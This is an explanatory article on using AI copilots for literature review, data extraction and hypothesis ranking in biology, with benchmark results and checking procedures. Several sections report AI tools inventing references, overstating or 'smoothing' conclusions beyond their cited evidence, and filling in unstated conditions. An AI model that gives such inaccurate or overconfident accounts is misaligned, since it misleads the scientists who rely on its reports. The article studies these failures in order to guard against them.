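Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models throughout. It first extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches them for anything that limits or contradicts it. The method then groups the evidence by the aspect of the conclusion it concerns, such as cost or accuracy. Finally, a judge compares the conclusion with the grouped evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that the smoothing is serious enough to mislead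 a reader.

The table gives the results published in October 2026 for ResearcherBench, the largest of four sets of research questions, with more than 400 claims per system.

| System | No smoothing (score 1) | Misleading (score 3 or more) | Severe (score 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol with search | 37% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna with search | 37% | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 19% | 51% | 4% |
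| QUEST (open) | 18% | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 14% | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 12% | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2% | 93% | 35% |

Results were similar for the other three sets of questions. Between 85% and 92% of Gemini's claims scored 3 or more, compared with 23% to 32% for the two GPT models. Gemini Deep Research also wrote the longest reports, which could partly explain its higher scores. The study did not test the newer GPT models.

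The comparison between systems is more reliable than the percentages. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and the judge came within one point of the first person's score on 93% of them. But when the judge scored a claim 3 or more, that person did so only 62% of the time. The true share of misleading claims could therefore be well below the figures in the table. Still, the gap between Gemini and the GPT models is too large for such disagreement to explain easily.

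One smoothed claim answered a question about continual learning, or how an AI model can learn new tasks without losing old skills. The report advised that protection for the parts of the model that store earlier learning should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The claim scored 4 because the cited papers also contained evidence that freezing works. When the researchers gave the agent the full papers and told it to match its claims to the evidence, its new claim scored 1. The new report still recommended protecting those parts, but it listed freezing as an option alongside the softer methods.

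The agents often oversimplified papers they had barely read. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which is shorter than most abstracts and unlikely to include a study's limitations. Providing the full papers helped only a little by itself. Instructing the agents to state the conditions and contrary findings for each conclusion also helped Luna only a little, and Sonnet 5 somewhat more. Doing both cut the share of misleading claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. A scientist can do the same by uploading the papers and giving the copilot these instructions.

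Singha Roy and colleagues saw more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, because the agent tended to drop qualifications to justify a choice. Asking under what conditions each approach works better doesn't require it to choose one. In the finished report, smoothing often shows in conclusive wording, such as a claim that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem when the evidence shows that it only reduces it. Another common sign is an untested combination, such as assuming that three techniques that each save computing time separately will save even more together.

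### How the work changes for drug-development researchers

Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026), in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, interviewed 13 people who use animal studies in drug research or oversee such studies. Some had found invented publications, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries in AI output, and their effort had shifted from finding papers to checking them. One reviewer of applications for animal experiments said AI now writes PubMed search terms within minutes, so reading the results is the slowest part of the job.

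A corporate animal welfare officer stopped using AI to find papers after finding too many invented sources. A data analyst never relied on one AI tool alone, for fear of missing studies. A pharmaceutical scientist had replaced most manual searching with AI tools, including Gemini Deep Research, but worried that AI might present animal results as more relevant to patients than the studies justify. Looking up references wouldn't reveal that overstatement. The person checking needs to know, for example, that a shrinking tumour in a mouse and five-year survival in a patient are different measures of success.

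All 13 interviewees worked in Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them mainly through professional contacts. The interviews show how checking can take up the time that faster searching saves, but not how often this happens.

### A procedure for checking a literature summary

The first step is to run any important search twice, using different methods. The biologist could use a deep research tool and then search PubMed herself, adding the gene's older names. A second AI tool is less useful if it draws on the same index, because both tools will miss the same papers. She should also search for the opposite result, with terms such as "no effect", because asking whether a gene causes resistance tends to bring up papers reporting that it does.

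The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many relevant papers both missed. If one search finds A relevant papers, the other finds B, and m appear in both, the estimated total is A·B/m. For example, if the searches find 40 and 30 papers, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 46 different papers, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from two rounds of trapping. The method assumes that the searches are independent, but most search tools tend to return the same prominent papers, so the real number missing is usually higher.

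Software should check every reference. It can confirm that the paper exists and that the identifier leads to a paper with the same title and authors. Russinovich and colleagues released a free program for this, RefChecker, which cost about four cents per paper in one large scan. A person should then check the references that the software can't match, since some will be real, by finding the paper itself or its record on the publisher's site. A Google Scholar entry is not enough, because invented references have begun to appear there after other papers cited them.

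This check should come after the last AI edit. Topaz told 林 that he began his audit after an AI tool added an invented reference to a commentary it was helping him polish. He had checked the references himself but missed the fake one, which the journal's editor noticed.

Tracing sentences to their sources takes much longer, so the scientist has to choose which ones to trace. She should trace every number, every claim that one thing causes another, and any sentence she will use to plan an experiment or support her own conclusions. She should also check sentences that compare methods or use words such as "proves", "always" or "best". The copilot can help by quoting the passage that supports each sentence. Searching the original paper for the quotation will show whether it is real, but she still has to read the surrounding text to see which cells, animals or patients the result came from and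 what limits the paper puts on it.

When a copilot draws a conclusion from several papers, a scientist can't check it against any single passage. She could instead list what each paper found, including null results, and write her own one-sentence conclusion before comparing it with the copilot's. If the copilot's is firmer, she should look for the evidence that justifies the difference.

Some decisions still require a systematic search, in which people choose the databases, search terms and selection rules in advance and record every step so that others can repeat it. This applies when the conclusion depends on finding nearly everything, as in a treatment guideline, a statistical analysis that pools many studies, or a claim that nobody has tried an experiment before. It also applies to applications to use animals, because reviewers need to know whether someone has already done the work. A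 copilot can draft the search terms and screen abstracts as a second reader. A person should run the search directly in the databases and save the exact terms and dates, because a deep research tool may return different papers the next time.

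## Extracting data from papers

After choosing which papers to use, scientists often have to copy the data into a table, with one row per experiment, for a statistical analysis or a computer model. People are slow at this and make mistakes. In an audit of 201 systematic reviews of harmful treatment effects, 85.1% contained at least one extraction error (cited in Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026, *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*). A copilot can fill in such a table within minutes, and a scientist can check each entry against the paper. But a number copied correctly from the paper can still be in the wrong row because it belongs to a different experiment.

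### Numbers and their conditions

Heart muscle contracts when calcium binds to a protein called troponin C. Biochemists describe how tightly it binds with the dissociation constant, Kd, which is the calcium concentration at which half the binding sites are full. Some papers give the association constant, K, instead:

K = 1/Kd

A Kd of 0.5 micromolar is therefore the same result as a K of 2 million per molar.

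A dissociation constant (Kd) for calcium means little without the conditions under which it was measured. Magnesium can occupy some of the sites that bind calcium, so *Physiology of intracellular calcium buffering* gives a Kd of about 100 nanomolar for those sites together with the magnesium level, 1 millimolar. Temperature also matters, as does whether the measurement used isolated protein or a whole muscle fibre with its membrane removed. If a computer model of a beating heart uses a value from cold, isolated protein, its output may be wrong even if the value was copied correctly.

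Romanov, Bax and Niederer tested whether language models could extract such values along with their conditions in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026). They checked the models' answers against a table from a 2006 review led by Niederer. They could obtain 18 of the table's 19 source papers, many of them decades old. These covered 39 sets of experimental conditions, and for each set the models had to report the species, temperature, troponin preparation, measurement method, magnesium concentration and both binding constants. The researchers gave seven models the same expert-written prompt and one paper at a time through the ordinary web interface, and ran each extraction five times.

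GPT-5.5 did best, getting an average of 95.7% of fields correct. The table shows how much the models varied between runs. The last column gives the share of fields each model got right in at least three of its five runs.

| Model | Worst run | Best run | Right in most runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.2% | 93.4% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
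| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.9% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.5% | 93.0% | 87.9% |

Kimi K2.6 looked nearly as good as GPT-5.5 in its best run, but none of its other four runs passed 81%, so testing it only once could have been misleading. Across all seven models, 76.4% of the fields were right in every run, 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. Repeating the extraction exposes the inconsistent fields but does not reveal those that are wrong every time. The study did not test the newer models that several of the companies have since released.

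The models were much better at finding numbers than at describing them. They got the two binding constants right in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the troponin preparation in only 80.7%. The 99% figures probably leave out measurements that a model missed, because the average for the constants across the seven models was about 95% when those counted as errors. The gap is still large, and the preparation is also harder to check than a constant printed on the page, because working it out may take a careful reading of the methods section.

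Some papers were hard for one model but not for another. On one paper from 1987, Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. On another from the same year, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The hardest papers reported the same affinity measured by two methods, or had tables that contradicted the value in the text. Two papers existed only as scanned images, and text-recognition software garbled the exponents, which can change a value by a factor of ten or more.

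The models also returned rows that nobody had asked for. GPT-5.5 produced about 105 extra rows on top of the 39 expected, or 2.7 for each expected row. The extra rows came from the papers but didn't answer the question, so someone had to filter them out.

Much of the accuracy came from the expert's prompt. Romanov and colleagues also had each model write its own prompt from a short brief and use it on eight of the papers. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3% overall, though only from 99.2% to 98.1% on the binding constants. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell most for the measurement method, by 27.5 percentage points. An expert knows which conditions matter and what people called them in the 1980s, and a short brief leaves most of that out.

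The human reference table had errors too: a wrong conversion factor between the two constants, a temperature of 25°C that should have read "room temperature", and magnesium values attached to the wrong measurements. The researchers noticed because nearly all the models disagreed with the table in the same places, and they corrected it before scoring. Ordinary software could have found the conversion error, since K multiplied by Kd must equal 1 in matching units. The methods section of the 2026 paper swaps the symbols for the two constants, which are easy to confuse.

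### When the agent has to find the papers

Accuracy fell sharply when Romanov and colleagues stopped supplying the papers and asked seven deep research tools to find up to 20 primary studies and extract the same values. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding an average of 53.7% of the 19 original references, with individual runs ranging from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%. Two of the seven tools invented references.

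Because so many papers were missing, most of the table was also missing or wrong. Even with five runs pooled, Opus 4.8 got only 39.9% of the fields right. When an agent found the right experiment and reported a binding constant, the value was within a factor of two of the reference 84% to 89% of the time. A value that close probably came from the right measurement, but it is often too rough for a computer model.

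The test was somewhat harsh because agents got no credit for finding relevant papers missing from the 2006 review, and with a limit of 20 papers, each such find took the place of one that counted. Paywalls may also have blocked access to some papers. Still, a scientist who needs a particular set of studies should choose the papers first and upload them, rather than ask for the finished table in one request.

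### Agreement between runs and models

Even without a reference table to show which entries are wrong, a scientist can see which ones change. Romanov and colleagues tested how useful this is on a task that didn't involve copying numbers. Guidelines for research on brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, recommend what papers should report, such as how many organoids the researchers sampled from each batch. The seven models and two reviewers with PhD-level training checked each of ten papers against 23 of these recommendations.

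The reviewers gave different answers in 20.9% of the 230 assessments. On the criteria about how organoids function, they disagreed half the time, and in every case the second reviewer accepted what the first did not. They probably had different ideas of how much detail counts as reporting something, which a written definition could settle. In *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026), 13 specialists extracted data about solar cells, and all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. That is a strict measure, because even if each specialist independently gave the standard answer 85% of the time, all 13 would do so only 12% of the time.

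Romanov and colleagues then compared the models with the reviewers on the questions where both reviewers agreed. When a model gave the same answer in all five runs, that answer matched the reviewers' in 93.2% of cases. With a 4–1 split, the majority answer matched in 65.0% of cases, and with a 3–2 split in 55.2%, little better than a coin toss. So even one different answer in five runs is reason enough to open the paper. These rates exclude questions on which the reviewers disagreed, so agreement with any one person across all questions would probably be lower.

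Asking different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly. Five runs of a single model matched the reviewers 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for a vote among three different models and 93.3% for a vote among five. Repetition removes a model's random errors, but a model that misinterprets a criterion will tend to do so every time.

Different models also share errors. If two models failed independently, with error rates e₁ and e₂, the chance of both failing on the same field would be:

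Both fail = e₁·e₂

Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, had two models extract 384 fields from eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. From their counts, GPT-5.2 gave a wrong or incomplete answer in 14.6% of fields and Gemini 3 Pro in 15.1%. Both models failed on the same field 45 times, compared with about eight if their errors were independent. Many of these answers were only incomplete, under a strict rule that required every mean, range and percentage, and the two models didn't always make the same mistake. But a field that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

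Agreement between models is more reliable for simple data fields than for those that need interpretation. In February 2026, Sanlier and colleagues queried four models about 91 papers on AI for brain imaging. When all four agreed, their answer had the same meaning as the experts' in 95.3% of cases. Under stricter scoring, which also counted many differences in wording as errors, unanimous answers were correct in 96.6% of cases for simple fields, 73.2% for moderately complex ones and 38.1% for those that needed the most interpretation. The last figure comes from only 21 unanimous answers, and differences in wording explain part of the drop. Even so, agreement among four models is much weaker evidence about a study's validation method than about a simple fact.

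### Reliability by type of field

A database can give its users reliability estimates along with the data. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a database of 10,258 papers on perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystals to turn light into electricity. Each record has 97 fields describing the best-performing cell in a paper. GPT-5 mini wrote the records, and then GPT-5 mini and another OpenAI model, o3, checked every field under written rules. The database includes a reliability estimate for each of seven categories of field.

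Extraction was most reliable for bibliographic details, the basic description of the cell, fabrication steps and electrical measurements. It was less reliable for the stack of layers and the synthesis of materials, and least reliable for stability tests, whose results depend on temperature, humidity, light and duration. Errors were usually plausible wrong values rather than blanks. Yao and colleagues also ran 18 models on 100 expert-annotated papers and found that strong and weak models did poorly on nearly the same fields. In stability fields, the most common mistake was filling in a condition the paper never stated.

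Yao and colleagues suggest accepting a single value automatically if the paper states it once, in one place. Under their proposal, software would check conditions for a particular processing step and values for a particular layer, using rules that experts have tested. Experts would still handle ordered sequences, concentrations with several parts, and stability protocols. Yao and colleagues have not yet tested this division of work from start to finish.

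Language models produced the reliability estimates, and one of the two judges was the model that had written the records. Users also can't tell from an estimate for a whole category whether a particular value is right. Overall accuracy can also overstate how well a system extracts data. On the 100 annotated papers, an empty record would score 36.4%, because the papers don't report many of the fields.

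The written rules specify when the checking model should treat two answers as the same, such as two names for one chemical, and when it shouldn't, such as a ratio written backwards. The rules mostly helped models that had been too strict, while models that had accepted wrong values kept accepting them.

Physical laws provide a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Shabih and colleagues automatically remove values that break theoretical limits on solar cells. Software can also recompute a cell's efficiency from its other measurements:

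Efficiency = voltage × current density × fill factor / power of the incoming light

Checking whether extracted values agree with each other can catch some errors. A solar cell with an open-circuit voltage of 1.15 volts, a short-circuit current density of 25 milliamps per square centimetre and a fill factor of 0.80 has an efficiency of 23% under light of 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. If the copilot extracts an efficiency of 18% from the paper's table, at least one of the values is wrong or comes from another cell. The check will miss an error if the copilot took all the values from the same wrong cell.

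### Reading values from figures

Many results appear only as points or bars in a figure. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models could read 1,119 values from figures in biology preprints whose authors had also released the underlying data. In these tests, run in autumn 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, reading 87.5% of the values to within 5% and 73.8% to within 2%. The researchers chose figures that were fairly easy to read, so models may do worse on messier ones, although newer models now exist.

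Some errors occurred because models tended to report the value of the nearest labelled tick on the axis. One bar had a true value of 4.99 and clearly extended past the last tick, at 4, yet eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4. A table with too many round numbers is therefore worth rechecking. Models also misjudged points between ticks on logarithmic axes, where a small distance can represent a large difference in value.

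Extracting values from the original data, when they are available, is far more reliable than reading them from figures. In a separate test on 500 questions, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 got 90.0% of the values right from the text and figures and 97.4% from the text and source tables, and using the tables cost about a quarter as much. Source tables can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that appeared to disagree with the data deposited for the same papers, which someone would notice only by looking at both.

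### Who does what

Suppose the biologist with the glioma cells wants to extract from 40 papers the dose of her drug that halves the survival of different cell lines. Before any model reads the papers, she chooses them and confirms that each is the kind of study she needs. One of the ten organoid papers was a concept paper, and only Opus 4.7 pointed this out without being prompted. She then defines every field, including the cell line, the length of exposure and the survival test, and lists the older names that papers use for them. Her prompt should state which value to take if a paper gives several, allow "not reported" as an answer, and ask for a supporting quotation with each entry. Extracting data from a few of the papers by hand will show where the definitions are unclear.

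A researcher could have three different models extract data from the same papers with the same prompt, use software to convert all the doses to the same unit, and compare the answers. If only one model is available, running it five separate times will at least show which entries change between runs.

She reads the paper wherever the models disagree. This is often quicker than starting from nothing. In Sanlier and colleagues' study, even when all four models gave different answers, one of them had the right meaning 96.2% of the time. She also checks the paper for fields that depend on interpretation, even when the models agree, for any value that could change her conclusion, and for a random sample of the remaining unanimous answers.

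The time saved depends on how many answers the reviewer accepts without checking. Sanlier and colleagues estimated that accepting every answer on which all four models agreed, and quickly checking those on which three agreed, would cut the reviewing work by about 59%, assuming a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full review. Of the accepted answers, 4.7% would have the wrong meaning. Accepting only unanimous answers in simple fields would let the reviewer skip about a quarter of the entries, and 3.4% of those would fail to match the reference, even under the stricter scoring.

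## Choosing hypotheses and experiments

Once the drug doses are in a table, the biologist has to decide what to test next. A copilot can give her fifty suggestions in a morning, but her laboratory may be able to run only five experiments this year. Many scientists already have growing backlogs of untested ideas, so more suggestions help only if the good ones come first.

### How Co-Scientist proposes and ranks ideas

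Google's Co-Scientist is a set of agents that run on the company's Gemini models. A scientist gives it a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with earlier papers attached. According to the survey *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing*, the system first turns the goal into a plan with constraints and criteria for judging ideas. A generation agent then searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. A reflection agent reviews them, first quickly, then with further searches, and breaks complicated hypotheses into parts to check.

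The ideas then compete in a tournament. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, compares its scoring to the Elo ratings of chess players. In chess, the winner of a game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. The gap between two ratings predicts the result:

Expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

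A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. A chess game has a definite winner, but in Co-Scientist an AI agent decides which of two hypotheses is better. A high rating therefore means that an idea does well in argument, not that it is true. Other agents combine and rework the leading ideas and feed lessons from the reviews back into the system. The scientist can add comments along the way and decides what to test.

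### How Robin connects papers to data

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and revises its hypotheses. According to Clinical Laboratory International, its main parts are two agents that search the literature, Crow and Falcon, and a third, Finch, that analyses laboratory data. *Nature* published papers on Robin and Co-Scientist on the same day in May 2026.

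*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) follows Robin through a project on dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that can damage central vision. Drawing on the literature, Robin proposed helping certain cells behind the retina swallow and break down debris. People ran the first experiments. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in cells treated with a compound that blocks ROCK enzymes, which help regulate this debris removal. Its analysis showed higher activity in *ABCA1*, a gene involved in moving fats out of cells. Robin later identified two more candidate drugs, ripasudil and KL001. *ABCA1* activity also rose in cells given ripasudil.

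Robin analyses the same data several times and reports the consensus, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*. As with repeated data extraction, this removes random errors but not a mistake that every run makes.

The laboratory also changed the experiment. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Robin had proposed using cells taken directly from retinal tissue and the natural debris they clear. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and beads, which were quicker and easier to get. A positive result then means that a cell line swallowed more beads, which is weaker support for the original idea. However, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports later validation in primary human cells, which are taken directly from tissue.

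### The bacterial puzzle

José Penadés's group at Imperial College London studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to inject its DNA into a new cell. Most phages infect only one species or strain, yet identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species. After years of experiments, the group found that the shells can leave a cell without tails and attach to tails from phages that infect other species, which they call "tail piracy" (He, Patkowski et al., 2025).

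Before publishing this result, the researchers put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first matched their finding. Google DeepMind reports that Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had seen his files, which it had not.

But much of the answer was already public. The group's paper *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023) states in its abstract that these elements need only tails from phages, and that they occur in both gram-positive and gram-negative bacteria, two very different groups. Co-Scientist had access to this paper. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from outside the cell. The researchers had assumed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, and Co-Scientist may have overlooked that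 supposed limit.

In Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and credits the system with putting them together. Other AI systems failed to find the answer, some even when the team gave them the paper describing it. His reply is fair, because combining published findings is much of what scientists want from a copilot, and specialists had missed this combination for years. However, the comparison is with AI systems from early 2025, and it rests on one question, which the researchers chose because they knew it had an interesting answer.

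The match also required no new experiment, since the group already had the result. It had no such result for the other four hypotheses. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, assessed all five and found that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Those ideas are interesting but have not yet been shown to be true.

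### The liver drugs

Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three types of protein that drugs could block, and Peltz chose two more types from the literature. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested drugs against all five in liver organoids grown from human stem cells.

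| Chosen by | Target | Drugs tested | Reduced fibrosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | HDAC | Vorinostat | Yes |
| Co-Scientist | BRD4 | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | Yes, all three |
| Co-Scientist | DNMT1 | GSK3685032 | No, and it was toxic |
| Peltz | EZH2 | GSK126 | No |
| Peltz | SMARCA2/4 | PFI-3 | No |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. If the five targets were split at random into a group of three and a group of two, both working targets would land in the group of three 30% of the time, so the result is quite compatible with Co-Scientist being no better than Peltz at choosing targets. Taken alone, two successes in three fit a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Peltz may also have had a harder job, because the paper describes his choices as two "other" targets, which suggests he picked from what Co-Scientist had left.

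The vorinostat result is still a useful lead, but the organoids had no immune cells. The researchers also added the drugs at the same time as the substance that triggers fibrosis, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring. Most patients would need treatment for scars they already have. Peltz told Dolan that his team is now working on established fibrosis.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring", which sounds more impressive than what the study found. In the paper, the 91% refers to changes in how DNA is packed. The fibrosis trigger changed the packing score of 636 genes, and with vorinostat, 91% fewer genes changed. A BRD4 inhibitor lowered the number by only 43% and still blocked fibrosis, so the figure is a poor guide to how much scarring a drug prevents.

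Tests this small can show that a copilot sometimes finds an idea that experts missed and that survives a first experiment, but not how often this happens or whether the next suggestion is as trustworthy. They also cover a narrow kind of question. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in the two *Nature* papers as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that".

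### The arithmetic of false leads

How far to trust a positive result depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. Call that share π. The power of an experiment is the chance that a true hypothesis gives a positive result, and α is the chance that a false one does. Then:

Share of positive results that are true = power·π / (power·π + α·(1 − π))

The table shows what happens to 1,000 hypotheses with a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05, both common choices in biology.

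| Share true, π | True and positive | False but positive | Positives that are true | Tests per true finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 62.5 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 240 | 35 | 87% | 4.2 |

A copilot can move a laboratory up or down this table. Suppose a tenth of the biologist's own ideas are true. Her copilot lists 500 ideas, of which 10 are true, and she can test 20. If the copilot's ranking is no better than chance, π falls to 0.02 and three quarters of her positive results will be false. To match her own ideas, the top 20 must include two true ones, five times the proportion in the whole list. If the top 20 include six true ones, π rises to 0.3, three times the proportion among her own ideas.

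Repeating the positive experiments weeds out most of the false positives. In the worst row, a second independent test of the 65 positives would leave about 13 true ones and two or three false ones, so 84% would be true. The second test needs to be independent because, if a fault in the assay caused the first false result, running the same assay again may well reproduce it. The formula covers only false positives in the experiment itself, so a drug that prevents scarring in organoids counts as a true finding even if it later fails in patients.

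### How well AI ranks hypotheses

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 AI systems propose hypotheses for the problems behind recent preprints, and asked the preprints' authors to rate them. The team received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, then had three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research) rate the hypotheses on the same scale.

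The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists'. The highest correlation on any quality was 0.35, so one set of ratings accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The judges scored most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, which gives little help to someone choosing five ideas out of fifty. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it picked the idea that the scientist considered more likely to be true 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

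Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the scientists may have been wrong too. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, so an AI judge that disagreed with them might sometimes have been right. All three judges are older models, and Co-Scientist was not among them. The study is good evidence that a chat assistant's score can't replace an expert's opinion, but it doesn't show how well either one predicts experimental results.

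Blekhman's reader suggests testing the ranking directly by including two or three low-ranked candidates in every screen and comparing their success rate with that of the top ones. This is a good idea, but it would take many screens. If 30% of the top-ranked ideas and 10% of the low-ranked ones are true, the experiments above would give positive results for about 28% and 13% of them. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 110 candidates of each kind, or 37 screens with three low-ranked candidates in each, so laboratories would have to pool their results.

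### What a person has to judge

Until such results exist, someone has to go through the list. They should check the copilot's claim that an idea is new with a separate search, using every name the gene or drug has had. Peltz told Dolan that he found seven papers in PubMed that mentioned vorinostat and liver fibrosis, but only two had tested the drug for that disease. Guan and colleagues cite three earlier studies with supporting data. The counts may differ because some papers call vorinostat SAHA. The idea was little explored rather than new. That is fine for a drug already approved for another disease, but it would matter in a patent application.

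The next step is to design an experiment that could prove the idea wrong. Suppose the copilot proposes silencing a gene in glioma cells and counting how many survive the drug. If silencing the gene makes the cells sick, almost any drug will kill more of them, and the result will look like a success even if the gene has nothing to do with resistance. The biologist also needs to test gene-silenced cells without the drug, and probably with a second, unrelated drug. Guan and colleagues handled a similar problem by counting cell nuclei as well as measuring the fluorescent signal from collagen-producing cells, because a drug that merely killed those cells would also have reduced the signal. Before starting, the biologist should write down which result would make her drop the idea. Copilots may need prompting for this, because every model that Bao and colleagues tested proposed "no effect" hypotheses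 less often than people did.

When choosing an experiment, a laboratory should also consider what else it could do with the time. Blekhman argues that generating hypotheses seldom holds research up. If reading and thinking of ideas take 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%, while one bad choice of experiment can waste months. A quick, inexpensive test that could rule an idea out should therefore come before a slow, expensive one that could support it.

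The ethics of an experiment also depend on π. If each test uses 20 mice, a true finding takes about 83 mice when 30% of the hypotheses are true and 1,250 when 2% are. A reviewer deciding whether an animal experiment is justified can reasonably ask where the hypothesis came from and what else supports it. A copilot can help draft the application, but the scientist and the ethics committee are responsible for the decision. The same is true of studies on patients and work with dangerous pathogens.

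### A narrower range of topics

A choice that makes sense for one laboratory can be bad for a field if everyone makes it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The researchers used software to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics are close together. They then took equal-sized samples of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and measured how much of the space each sample covered.

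The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had good personal reasons to keep using it. Papers that cited AI research also engaged 22% less with one another. The narrowing seems to occur mainly because AI research is concentrated in areas that already have plenty of data.

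Most of those papers used older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than copilots. The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a measure of how much science as a whole has shrunk. Evidence on language models is more recent and less settled. Bao and colleagues found that models without step-by-step reasoning proposed very similar hypotheses for the same problem, while reasoning models proposed more varied ones. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, so switching supplier may not add much variety. In 38.9 million papers from medicine and social science, the share reporting no null results had been falling for years but rose after the release of ChatGPT. The timing suggests ChatGPT may have contributed, but other things also changed after 2022.

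Similar suggestions also make false leads more common. If a copilot leads 20 laboratories to the same false hypothesis and each tests it with an α of 0.05, the chance that at least one gets a positive result is 64%, and that laboratory is the most likely to publish. The biologist can protect herself a little by writing down her own ideas before she opens the copilot, and by asking colleagues about unpublished failures so that she doesn't repeat them.

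## Drafting and adapting laboratory protocols

After choosing an experiment, a biologist needs a protocol, a set of written instructions exact enough for a colleague to follow. Scientists usually adapt a published method or a colleague's notes to their own samples, reagents and instruments, and a copilot can draft the adapted version within minutes. The draft may look complete but still fail in the lab, sometimes only after days of work.

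### What a protocol has to fix

A protocol must specify the materials, their amounts, the order of the steps, conditions such as temperature and time, the controls, and the points where work can stop. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) gives a typical short protocol, which joins a gene to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy). It lists 100 nanograms of plasmid, 64.3 nanograms of the gene, and 10 microlitres of a double-strength enzyme mix in a total volume of 20 microlitres. The tube stays at 50°C for 30 minutes, then at 4°C until someone retrieves it.

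The reader still has to calculate the volume that contains 100 nanograms from the concentration of the plasmid stock. The recipe also gives no order for adding the ingredients and no controls, such as a tube without the gene to show how many bacterial colonies appear anyway. An experienced scientist fills in these details without thinking, but a protocol for someone else has to include them.

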